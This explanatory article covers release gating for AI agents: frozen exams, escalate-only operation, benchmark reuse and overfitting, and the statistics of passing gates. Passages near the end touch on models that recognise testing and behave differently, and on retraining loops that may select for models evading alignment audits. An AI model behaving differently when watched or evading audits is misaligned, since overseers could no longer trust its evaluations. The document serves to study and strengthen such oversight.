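# Frozen evaluation exams, release gates and escalate-only operation for AI systems

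## The procedure in outline: a fixed exam, a series of gates, limited authority

An organisation can use a three-part procedure to decide when an AI system may act on its own. It writes an exam and fixes the pass mark before it tests the system. It sets up a series of gates, which are decision points that the system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Until the system has passed them, the organisation runs it in escalate-only mode, in which it may flag a case or refer it to a person but may not approve, close or carry out anything. The three parts come from separate literatures, and "escalate-only" is not a standard term.

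The procedure governs a system's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, as distinct from what it is able to do. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as issuing a payment, as well as producing text.

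### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose a company receives 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. Staff now decide all of them, and the company wants an AI agent to approve refunds eventually. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists authorising large refunds among the actions that should have human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The steps below make that confidence measurable.

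The company first writes an exam from old requests whose outcomes it knows. The miss rate is a more useful pass mark than overall accuracy, because an agent that approves everything is right on 980 of every 1,000 requests. The miss rate is the share of cases needing a person's attention that the agent fails to flag. The company also has to limit the share of honest requests that the agent flags, because an agent could avoid all misses by flagging everything, which would save no work.

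The exam needs enough frauds to measure the miss rate. Bobriakov (2026), in *The Evaluation Layer Every Production AI System Needs*, suggests starting with 50 to 200 cases and deliberately over-representing the expensive or high-risk ones. This is a consultant's rule of thumb, but the refund figures support over-representing frauds. A random draw of 200 requests would contain only about four, so a single miss would change the measured miss rate by about 25 percentage points.

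The company takes 200 frauds, ten days' worth, and adds 300 honest requests. To pass, an agent may miss at most 10 frauds and flag at most 15 honest requests, which is 5% of each. On an ordinary day, an agent with exactly these error rates would catch 19 of the 20 frauds and flag 49 honest requests. Staff would receive 68 flags, fewer than a third of them frauds. The company should do this arithmetic before setting the pass mark, because a stricter limit on one kind of error usually means more of the other.

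It then locks the exam and moves the agent through the stages in the table. The money limits are only illustrations.

| Stage | Requests | What the agent may do | Who decides the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The 500 old requests | Give an answer for scoring | Nobody; the outcomes are known |
| Shadow mode | All 1,000 a day | Give an answer that goes into a log | Staff, without seeing the log |
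| Escalate-only mode | All 1,000 a day | Flag a request or refer it to staff | Staff, with the flags in view |
| Small refunds | All 1,000 a day | Approve up to $50 and refer the rest | The agent up to the limit, staff for the rest |
| Larger refunds | All 1,000 a day | Approve up to $500 and refer the rest | The agent up to the higher limit, staff for the rest |

In shadow mode, which some fields call a silent trial, the system runs on real cases and the company records its outputs but lets them affect nothing. This exposes the agent to whatever has changed since the old requests came in, such as a new product line, a redesigned form or a new kind of fraud. In escalate-only mode, the staff see the agent's flags, so its mistakes can do harm even though it has no power to approve requests. Clerks who have come to trust it may look less carefully at the 932 requests it left unflagged. The World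 Economic Forum warns of this tendency, which is usually called automation bias.

When the company first lets the agent approve refunds, it starts with small ones because a wrong approval costs at most $50. Widening a system's authority in this way is called promotion, and withdrawing it is called demotion. The rules for both need their own numbers, which the company should also write down before it sees how the agent performs.

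### What the company has to lock

A frozen exam is an evaluation in which the organisation fixes the cases, answer key, scoring rules and pass mark before it tests the candidate. It must also fix the harness and the exact version under test so that it knows what the result refers to.

The answer key is frozen along with the cases. Some refund requests are hard to classify, such as one from a customer who did return a parcel but claimed for a more expensive item. If staff settle these cases after reading the agent's answers, they may drift towards its view. The scoring rules are also fixed in advance, since choosing them afterwards could bias the result just as much. A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so Bobriakov advises running important cases several times and taking either the median or the worst result. An agent that catches a certain fraud in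 two runs out of three passes that case under the median rule but fails it under the worst-result rule. If a second model marks the answers, the scoring rules should also specify its version.

The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time or cost. It can affect scores more than the choice between two models does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on the same semi-private set of puzzle games under two harnesses. With the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, the best score was 62.7%. With a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3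 benchmark* (2026), published about five weeks earlier, described a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers can easily miss such a difference. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. The refund company could make the same mistake. If its agent passes the exam with access to each customer's full purchase history, that pass does not apply to a live system that supplies only the last three orders.

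The version under test includes everything that can change the agent's behaviour: the instructions, the tools and the underlying model. The World Economic Forum therefore asks companies to tie their evaluation evidence to one specific configuration. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that when companies measure quality only at release, an outside supplier's model updates can reduce it unnoticed. Companies therefore have to run the exam again on each new version, though a sensible company will treat a corrected typo in the instructions differently from a new power to issue payments. AWS lists giving both the same light review as a common fault.

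Locking can be simple. The research paper *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) follows a protocol that archives a file and its hash before any measurement. The file contains the thresholds, test sets, statistics and even the wording of possible conclusions. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string, so an outsider can check that nobody has edited the criteria. The paper uses MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two files with the same hash; SHA-256 is safer. Research registries serve the same purpose by keeping a dated copy of the criteria.

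Some protocols lock a good deal more. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI agents that do research, requires registration of the budgets, the baseline for comparison, the rule for stopping and the statistical analysis. Its first gate also shows how to write a pass mark that allows for chance:

LCB[μ(A) − μ(b)] ≥ δ

Here μ(A) is the average score of the candidate's work over the whole population of cases, μ(b) is the baseline's average score over the same population, and δ is the smallest gain worth having. LCB is the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the difference between the two averages. The candidate has to beat the baseline by a useful margin even on this estimate, so it is less likely to pass because of a lucky sample. For the refund company, the baseline might be the fraud filter it already uses.

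A frozen exam must still allow honest corrections, because answer keys contain errors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a check of the items and scoring code before the run and a record afterwards of any departure from the plan. In *Located but Not Releasable*, an amendment counts only if the researchers archive it before the data it governs exist.

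### Freezing and sealing

Freezing the exam stops people from moving the pass mark after they have seen the results. Suppose a release date is near and the agent has missed 12 frauds when the limit was 10. Somebody might argue for passing it anyway because two of the frauds were for tiny sums. Bobriakov calls this "negotiating with data" and argues that a gate set after the results gives no protection, because the team will always find a way to describe the current version as acceptable. *Located but Not Releasable* reports that one frozen criterion required at least 25 measurable cases out of 50, and the researchers recorded a failure when they obtained 11.

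Freezing the exam does not, however, prevent teaching to the test, which means making changes that raise the exam score without an equal gain on new cases of the same kind. Suppose the agent misses 14 frauds and fails. The engineers read the 14 cases, add an instruction to deal with each, and run the same exam again. Now the agent misses six and passes. The cases, the key and the pass mark are unchanged, but the agent may be no better at catching new frauds than before. This can happen without any dishonesty, because engineers normally fix the errors they can see.

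A sealed set of exam cases, which neither the system nor the people improving it have seen, protects against this. The engineers get a separate development set that they may use freely, so its results cannot be used to certify the system. Sealing also guards against contamination, the presence of exam cases or answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the exam. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes a service that works this way. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme tests submitted models on unpublished data in an isolated environment, so developers learn their scores without obtaining the data. The programme is new and started with three tests and results from a single model.

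Sealing the exam is not enough if the company takes it repeatedly. Engineers learn a little about the hidden cases from each score, and with enough attempts some version will pass partly by luck. The number of times the set is used therefore needs a limit, which has to be worked out statistically. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* counts every audit that is started, even if it is never finished, against an error budget fixed beforehand.

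An organisation can have either protection without the other. An outside body might keep the 500 refund requests secret while the company decides, after seeing the score, that 12 misses are acceptable. Li (2026), *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, provides an example of the reverse in a study of a model that reads clinical trial reports. Li registered four required pass criteria before any model had made a prediction on the 1,218 test questions. A second model then took the same test, under criteria fixed in an amendment that Li filed before that model had made any test predictions. As Li states, this was the second use of the test questions. Readers can trust that the criteria did not change, but should give the second result somewhat less weight than one from unused questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also treats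 the two protections as separate reforms. It proposes pre-registration to prevent people from reinterpreting results afterwards, and restricted test sets held by independent bodies because public ones wear out.

### Two settings

The refund company gives permissions to one agent in one line of work. It knows what the agent is for, can draw exam cases from its own records, and can withdraw the permission the same afternoon. Guidance for this setting has multiplied, and the terms vary. The World Economic Forum proposes a written authorisation for each use of an agent, with "phase gates" between design, deployment and operation and "promotion gates" before any increase in authority. AWS sorts an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. A Microsoft tutorial gives each requested action one of three outcomes: allow, deny or escalate to a person.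 Escalate-only mode amounts to removing "allow" from that list. All this is advice from working groups and suppliers. The Forum's guide draws on workshops and interviews, and does not compare companies that followed it with companies that did not.

A laboratory releasing a general model, by contrast, cannot list the uses in advance and may be unable to reverse the release, especially if it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Many of its exams test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a high score is a reason to hold the model back. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for such tests, asks laboratories to name the exact version tested and state which results would establish or rule out a capability of concern. A laboratory may combine the scores with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument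 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Instead of a limit like the $50 one, it often restricts who gets the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, describes a release to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users over the following days.

The two settings overlap when the refund company builds its agent on a laboratory's model. The laboratory's tests may show that the model gives little help to a weapons maker, but they don't measure the miss rate on refund fraud, so the company has to measure that itself.

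### The main disagreement

Supporters of the procedure want an AI system's authority to depend on evidence judged by criteria set in advance. Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, argues in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* that agencies should ask what authority they are giving an AI and what evidence justifies it, rather than whether the AI is safe enough. The EU's AI Act, as given in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, makes part of this idea law by requiring that high-risk systems be tested before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Critics doubt that a fixed exam can be relied on so heavily. AWS warns that when nobody refreshes a test set, scores stay good while real failures go undetected. Models with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that someone is testing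 them, may also behave differently under test. And some failures may appear only in real use. For example, fraudsters who discover that refunds under $50 are approved without human review will start claiming $49, and an exam built from last year's requests cannot include that pattern. NIST (2026), in a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, says such monitoring is necessary partly because of unforeseen outputs and the unexpected consequences of new settings. Many supporters accept that some failures may appear only in use and ask for monitoring as well. The two sides still disagree about how much authority a system should receive on the basis of an exam, before there is any record of its behaviour in use.

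## What repeated use does to a fixed exam

Even a sealed exam loses value with repeated use, because people can fit a system to the exam using only its scores. How quickly this happens depends on whether they only pick the highest-scoring of many versions or also use earlier scores to design the next one.

### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 400 cases. A version gets 360 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6 cases, or 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 90 + 1.87 × 1.5 = 92.8%, even though it is no better than the other 19. If the company reports that score, it will overstate the version's accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points.

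Real versions usually share most of their parts, so they tend to fail on the same cases. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation halves to about 1.4 points, because only luck that differs between versions can raise one score above the rest. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, a term that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to benchmarks for language models. Testing the winner once more on cases that played no part in choosing it removes the inflation, so its expected score there is 90%.

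### Climbing on the scores alone

Selection is the milder problem. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack by which somebody who knows nothing about the subject, and sees nothing but total scores, can do well on a yes/no exam. With 1,000 items and 100 trial answer sheets, it works like this:

1. Fill in 100 sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit them. The scores average 500, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2 = 15.8 items.
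2. Keep each sheet that scored above 500. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below, which turns 490 right into 510. A score lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, or 12.6 items, so the 100 sheets now average 512.6. Any single answer on them has a 51.26% chance of being right.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the 100 sheets. A vote is right 51.26% of the time and wrong 48.74% of the time, so the correct answer leads by 100 × 0.0252 = 2.5 votes on average. Chance moves this lead up or down with a standard deviation of √100 = 10 votes. The correct answer is therefore 0.25 standard deviations ahead, and it wins about 60% of the time.
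4. Submit the majority sheet. It scores about 600 out of 1,000.

The same person would score 50% on a new exam, since the coin tosses contained no knowledge. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the sheets that scored below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about 50 voters and a score of about 57%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) improves the attack by giving more weight to sheets whose scores were further from half. With the numbers above, that would raise the result to about 62%.

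Ordinary development can raise a system's score on a fixed exam without improving the system. Suppose an engineer tries 100 small changes to a prompt, keeps those that raised the score and combines them. Even if none of the changes does anything, the combination will look like an improvement. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of a more careful version of this process. An analyst had 10,000 cases for building a classifier and another 10,000 for checking it, each with 10,000 attributes that had no connection to the correct answer. The analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the answer in the first set, dropped any whose correlation the second set did not confirm, and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%.

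### How fast the error grows

Theory gives two rates for this error. For versions that the developers choose before seeing any scores, the starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that one version's score on n cases differs from its true rate by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). With k versions, the chance that any of the k scores is that far off is at most k times as large:

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

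To keep this chance small as k grows, ε has to grow in proportion to √(log k / n). The argument assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the population the system will face and that each is scored between 0 and 1. The versions' errors need not be independent.

When each version may depend on earlier scores, the formula no longer applies, because the choice of version now depends on the cases. Dwork and colleagues repair it by counting the possible versions. If each answer is a single bit, such as pass or fail, then k answers can form 2^k different histories, and each history might lead the developers to a different version. The bound therefore has to cover 2^k versions, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the error can reach about √(k / n). Full scores carry more than one bit each, but this adds only a logarithmic factor. The bound keeps the same assumptions about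 the cases and makes none about how the developers use the scores, so it describes the worst case. The coin-toss attack shows that this worst case can occur on yes/no exams.

For an exam of 1,000 cases, the two rates (with natural logarithms and without constant factors) compare as follows.

| Attempts | Error rate, versions fixed in advance | Error rate, versions that use earlier scores | Score of the coin-toss attack |
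|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10 points | 53% |
| 100 | 7 points | 32 points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 100 points | 79% |

Most developers do much better than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. One explanation is that many exams offer more than two answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of options. On ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test pictures and 1,000 categories, their best attack gained about 3% after 5,000 queries. The refund company from the previous section lacks this protection because its agent has only two answers, fraud or no fraud. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers mostly react to clear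 improvements over the previous best and ignore the noise below it.

Neither explanation is very reassuring when software does the development, because an automated search makes far more attempts than a person and can react to differences a person would ignore. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies loops in which a language model keeps rewriting a program to raise its score, and treats them as a case of the same problem, where the overfitting is in the program's code. A large reanalysis described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found that overfitting from tuning a model's settings is common and usually mild, but sometimes severe.

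### Two ways to ration feedback

In 2015 two related groups of researchers proposed placing an algorithm between the developers and the sealed set, so that the developers could keep asking questions while learning less about the cases.

Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, is the main form of what they call a reusable holdout, "holdout" being their word for a sealed set. It needs a development set of the same kind of cases, a tolerance T and a budget B. For each version it does the following:

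1. It computes the version's average score on the development set and on the sealed set.
2. It checks whether the two differ by more than T, after adding a little random noise to T.
3. If they don't, it returns the development score, which the developers already know.
4. If they do, it returns the sealed score with fresh noise added, and reduces B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

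Suppose T is four points and a version scores 94% on the development set. If it scores 93% on the sealed set, the developers will almost certainly see 94% again and learn only that the gap is small. If it scores 86%, they will see something like 86.5% and lose one unit of budget. Developers cannot use the answers to fit a version to particular sealed cases, because the noise makes each answer depend very little on any single case, a property called differential privacy. In the experiment with meaningless attributes, the same analyst no longer overfitted to the second set, and Thresholdout estimated the accuracy to within about four points.

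Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, puts the number of permitted uses at roughly the square of the number of sealed cases. This describes only how the limit grows, and the constants make the actual requirement very large. For answers within five points of the truth on 100 versions, with a 5% chance of any failure, the theorem in Dwork and colleagues' paper requires over 5 million sealed cases even with a budget of one. They say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran their experiment with looser ones. A company with 500 cases can use the idea without the theorem's guarantee.

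The Ladder is simpler and suits competitions, in which the organiser only has to know the best score so far. It has a step size, say one point:

1. It scores the new version on the sealed set.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than one step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

With a published best of 90%, a version that scores 90.6% gets the reply "90%", and one that scores 91.4% gets "91%". The published best can rise at most 100 times, however many versions the developers submit. This allows far fewer possible histories than publishing every score would, and Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows only as the cube root of log(kn) / n. In the coin-toss attack, only about five of 100 random sheets will set a new record, so the attacker has five useful sheets to combine instead of 100. In a test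 on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

The Ladder has two weaknesses that matter for a gate. First, it assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and three teams that test the same agent separately would count as three accounts. Second, it assumes a single score, but the refund exam has two (the miss rate and the share of honest requests flagged), and a laboratory may report dozens.

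Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that extra criteria can undo most of the protection, because a version can be the best in many different senses. If users can weight the criteria freely, a number of criteria proportional to log k is enough to restore the worst-case rate, at which the number of cases needed grows as √k. They also tested attacks on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent some questions to one model and the rest to another, and the final submission combined the rules that had done well. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall average, the final submission came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. This figure rose to 95% when the attacker saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had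 beaten outright. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Rules for a sealed exam

A company can apply the theory without using either algorithm. The first rule is not to explore on the sealed set. Engineers choose among their 20 versions using the development set, then test only the version they mean to deploy on the sealed set. Kaggle similarly uses one part of its hidden data for the public ranking during a competition and another part to decide the winner at the end.

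The second rule is to report only a single pass or fail verdict for all the criteria together. How well this protects the exam depends on the pass mark. The coin-toss attack needs to know only whether each sheet scored above or below half, so a pass mark of 50% would give the attacker all the information the attack needs. With a pass mark of 60%, practically every random sheet would fail, and the attacker would learn nothing from 100 identical verdicts. Dwork and colleagues build a second algorithm, SparseValidate, on this principle. It answers yes-or-no questions about the sealed set until it has given a fixed number of answers in total or a fixed number of rare ones.

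A gate fits the principle well if the company stops at the first pass. Until then the developers have heard only "fail", so only one sequence of results is possible, and their next version cannot have drawn on anything else from the sealed set. The chance that some unfit version passes is then at most the sum of the chances for each attempt, so the company can calculate a limit on attempts. The refund exam allows 10 misses in 200 frauds. An agent that really misses 10% of frauds would pass that part about 0.8% of the time, so six attempts keep the total risk below 5%. An agent that misses 7% would pass about one time in six, so the limit is much weaker against it, and only a larger exam would fix that.

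The calculation doesn't hold if the engineers read the cases the agent got wrong. It also changes if the company keeps using the set after a pass. If the company allows up to two passes in the first six attempts, there are 22 possible sequences of pass/fail results, and the bound on the probability of a false pass at the seventh attempt rises from 0.8% to about 18%.

Hardt doubts that such restrictions work. He calls attempts to limit what data scientists do in practice "ill-fated" and would rather give them tools that tolerate repeated testing. His example, an internal benchmark that a company uses to test improvements before putting them into production, is close to the refund company's position. His objection is strong against a limit on experiments but weaker against a limit at the gate, because the engineers can still run as many experiments as they like on the development set.

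The third rule is to publish a hash of the exam file before the first attempt. The file should include a long random string. An answer key for 20 yes/no cases has only about a million possible versions, and without the string, anybody who had the questions could hash every version and find the right key. A hash does not show how many times the company used the exam, so the company also needs somebody outside the development team to keep a log of attempts.

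The last rule covers when to retire the exam. Thresholdout has such a rule built in, because it stops answering when its budget runs out. The refund company could reasonably retire its exam after the sixth attempt, after the first pass, if any case leaks to the engineers, or on a date after which the frauds are too old to represent current ones. Retired cases can join the development set, where the engineers can read them.

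### Retraining after an alarm

AI laboratories face a less clear-cut version of the same problem when they test whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a loop for the first systems with roughly human-expert abilities. Developers fine-tune a model and audit it several times along the way, using many methods, such as inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of a problem, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once the audits find nothing, they release the model gradually, and they return to the loop if monitoring in use reveals a problem. The audits are like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

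Each pass through the loop applies some selection pressure against the bumpers, so a model that finally gets through may be one that evades them. Anthropic considers it plausible that developers with excellent versions of all the bumpers could run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, "even a handful of iterations could lead to failure". The essay offers no measurements for either estimate. According to the essay, how many passes are safe depends partly on how likely misalignment seemed at the start.

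When many models in a row fail the audits, developers should be less confident in the one that finally passes, even if the audits are as accurate as ever. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, about one in 11 of the models that pass is misaligned, whether it passed on the first run or the tenth. If 99% of runs produce a misaligned model, the figure is about nine in ten. The developers don't know which rate is true, but nine alarms in a row would be evidence for the higher one, because they would happen less than once in a thousand times at the lower rate and about one time in three at the higher.

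The audits may catch fewer misaligned models over time, because the developers use each alarm to change the training. Anthropic wants them to fix the cause and not just mask the first symptoms, but an audit that has stopped raising alarms looks the same in both cases. If the share of misaligned models that the audits catch falls from 90% to 50%, then in the first world one in three models that pass is misaligned.

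The error bounds above don't measure this. They cover only the chance variation in which cases were drawn, which shrinks as the set grows. If an audit misses some kind of misalignment in every case, adding cases doesn't help. The developers also learn far more from an alarm than they would from a bare "fail", because they study what went wrong in detail. The closest equivalent to a sealed set is an audit method kept out of the loop. Similarly, according to a note in the essay, the more iterations the developers need, the more desirable it is to find new bumpers they can introduce late in the process. Once a reserved method raises an alarm and the developers retrain in response, it becomes part of the loop, so a laboratory that expects many rounds would need several in reserve.

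### Frozen or renewed

If repeated use makes an exam less reliable, the obvious remedy is to keep replacing its cases. New cases from the same population are independent of earlier scores, so the assumption behind the ordinary error calculation holds again. They also cannot have been in the training data of a model trained before they existed, and they reflect changes in the world, such as new kinds of fraud. The refund company can do this easily because it sees 200 new frauds every ten days. It is much harder for a laboratory that needs specialists to write and check every question.

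New questions help only at the moment they replace the old ones. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly refresh its questions, was one of the four benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked. They used a stored edition from October 2024, and the false-winner rate with the richer feedback was 88%. An exam that changes every quarter stays fixed for three months at a time, so it still needs a limit on attempts.

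The main drawback of replacing the exam's cases is that scores from different dates are no longer comparable. If an agent scores 90% in March and its successor scores 86% on new cases in June, the successor may be worse or the new cases may be harder. Keeping the difficulty constant is hard even when people try. Researchers who rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks by the original procedures saw accuracy fall by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that a shift in the cases explains most of the drop. Some benchmark designers don't try to keep the difficulty constant and instead collect questions that current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such "dynamic" benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

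If the March agent still exists, the company can run it on the June exam and compare the two agents directly. If a supplier has withdrawn the underlying model, the company can instead compare the agents' scores on anchor cases, which appear in both exams. Suppose 100 of the 400 cases are anchors, and each agent gets 90% of them right. This is weak evidence that the agents are equally good and that the other 300 cases have become harder. With only 100 anchors, each score has a standard error of three points. If the agents' errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about four points, which is as large as the drop the company wants to explain.

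Anchors also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because they are the only part of the exam that the company keeps reusing. If the engineers learn what the anchors are, the new agent will do too well on them, the other cases will look harder than they are, and the company may excuse a real decline. The company can reduce this risk by not telling the engineers which cases are anchors or how agents scored on them, and by using each group of anchors to link only two successive exams. However, error accumulates across a chain of such links. If each link has an independent standard error of four points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of eight.

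## What passing a series of gates shows

Passing a gate is evidence that a system is fit only if an unfit system would probably have failed. That depends on how many cases each gate tests and, when there are several gates, on whether they miss the same faults.

### What one pass establishes

If a system fails a proportion p of all cases and the cases are independent, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A company whose system passes all 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 cases less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what share of the candidate systems were unfit to begin with.

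Solving for n gives the number of clean cases needed to show a reliability R (one minus the failure rate) with confidence C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate: 299 cases for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of cases, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without a failure only about 22% of the time. The company can allow some failures if it adds cases. One failure in 473 cases, or two in 628, also shows a rate below 1%, and the same system would pass the 628-case exam about 39% of the time.

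The refund company's exam allows 10 misses in 200 frauds, or 5%. If an agent misses exactly 10, the result shows, at 95% confidence, only that its true miss rate is no more than a little over 8%. To show a rate below 5% at the same confidence, the company could allow at most four misses. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would pass this stricter exam 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% would pass only 63% of the time.

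All these figures assume independent cases. If the company makes 300 cases by rewording each of 30 requests ten ways, and the agent always treats the ten versions alike, the company has only 30 independent cases. If the agent passes all 300, that shows a failure rate below 9.5%, not below 1%.

A gate can apply such bounds directly, with a third outcome for inconclusive results. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two filters on an agent that works in a sandboxed command line. Each filter refuses actions that a monitoring model scores as risky and lets the agent try something else. The rule, set in advance, approved a filter only if the upper 95% bound on the share of harmful runs was at most 25% and the lower bound on the share of successful runs was at least 37%. A log of 7,200 runs without a filter was inconclusive for both filters because it had no examples of what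 the agent does after a refusal. The researchers then reran only the runs that a filter would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the sandbox. They estimated that 27.9% of runs would be harmful with one filter and 15.8% with the other, so they declined the first and approved the second. Live runs led to the same decisions, with 28.8% and 16.5% of runs harmful. The reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both filters live.

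Small differences between systems take many runs to establish. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tests a statistical certificate for the best of several actions an agent might take to recover from a failure. When the best action's success rate led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to certify it 97.9% of the time. When it led by six points, even 512 runs per action were almost never enough. A simple pass mark needs far fewer runs to give a definite answer, but the paper finds that answer uninformative about quality.

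### Failures too rare for an exam

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

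That case requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths. If the cars really cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they are more common. About two months of driving without an injury would be enough to demonstrate that the fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

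Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

The refund company would face the same problem with a fault that makes the agent empty a customer's account once in a million requests. Showing that the fault is rarer than that would take 3 million clean requests, or more than eight years of the company's traffic. If one request in 1,000 creates the conditions for the fault, a simulator that always creates them needs only 3,000 clean cases. But the company has to know what those conditions are, and the agent has to behave in the simulation as it would with real requests. The company can also limit the damage instead of trying to prove the fault is rare, for instance by having the payment system reject any refund over $50.

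### Several gates together

Suppose an unfit system has a 20% chance of passing any one gate. If the results at three gates are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If the gates share a weakness, so that an unfit system that passes one also passes the others, the chance is still 20%.

Even a partial overlap in the faults that gates miss makes a series of gates much less effective. Suppose 10% of unfit systems have a fault that none of the gates can detect, and the other 90% pass each gate about 11% of the time. Each gate still passes 20% of unfit systems, so it looks as good as before when the company examines it alone. But about 10% of unfit systems now pass all three gates, and adding more gates with the same blind spot can't reduce that figure below 10%.

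Gates also stop some fit systems. A fit system that passes each gate 95% of the time passes three gates only 86% of the time, if its failures are random and independent. The table shows the consequences when half of all candidates are unfit.

| | One gate | Three gates, no shared blind spot | Three gates, partly shared | Three gates, fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit systems that pass | 20% | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
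| Fit systems that pass | 95% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Share of passing systems that are unfit | 17% | 0.9% | 11% | 19% |

With a fully shared blind spot, three gates are slightly worse than one, because they reject more fit systems and no more unfit ones.

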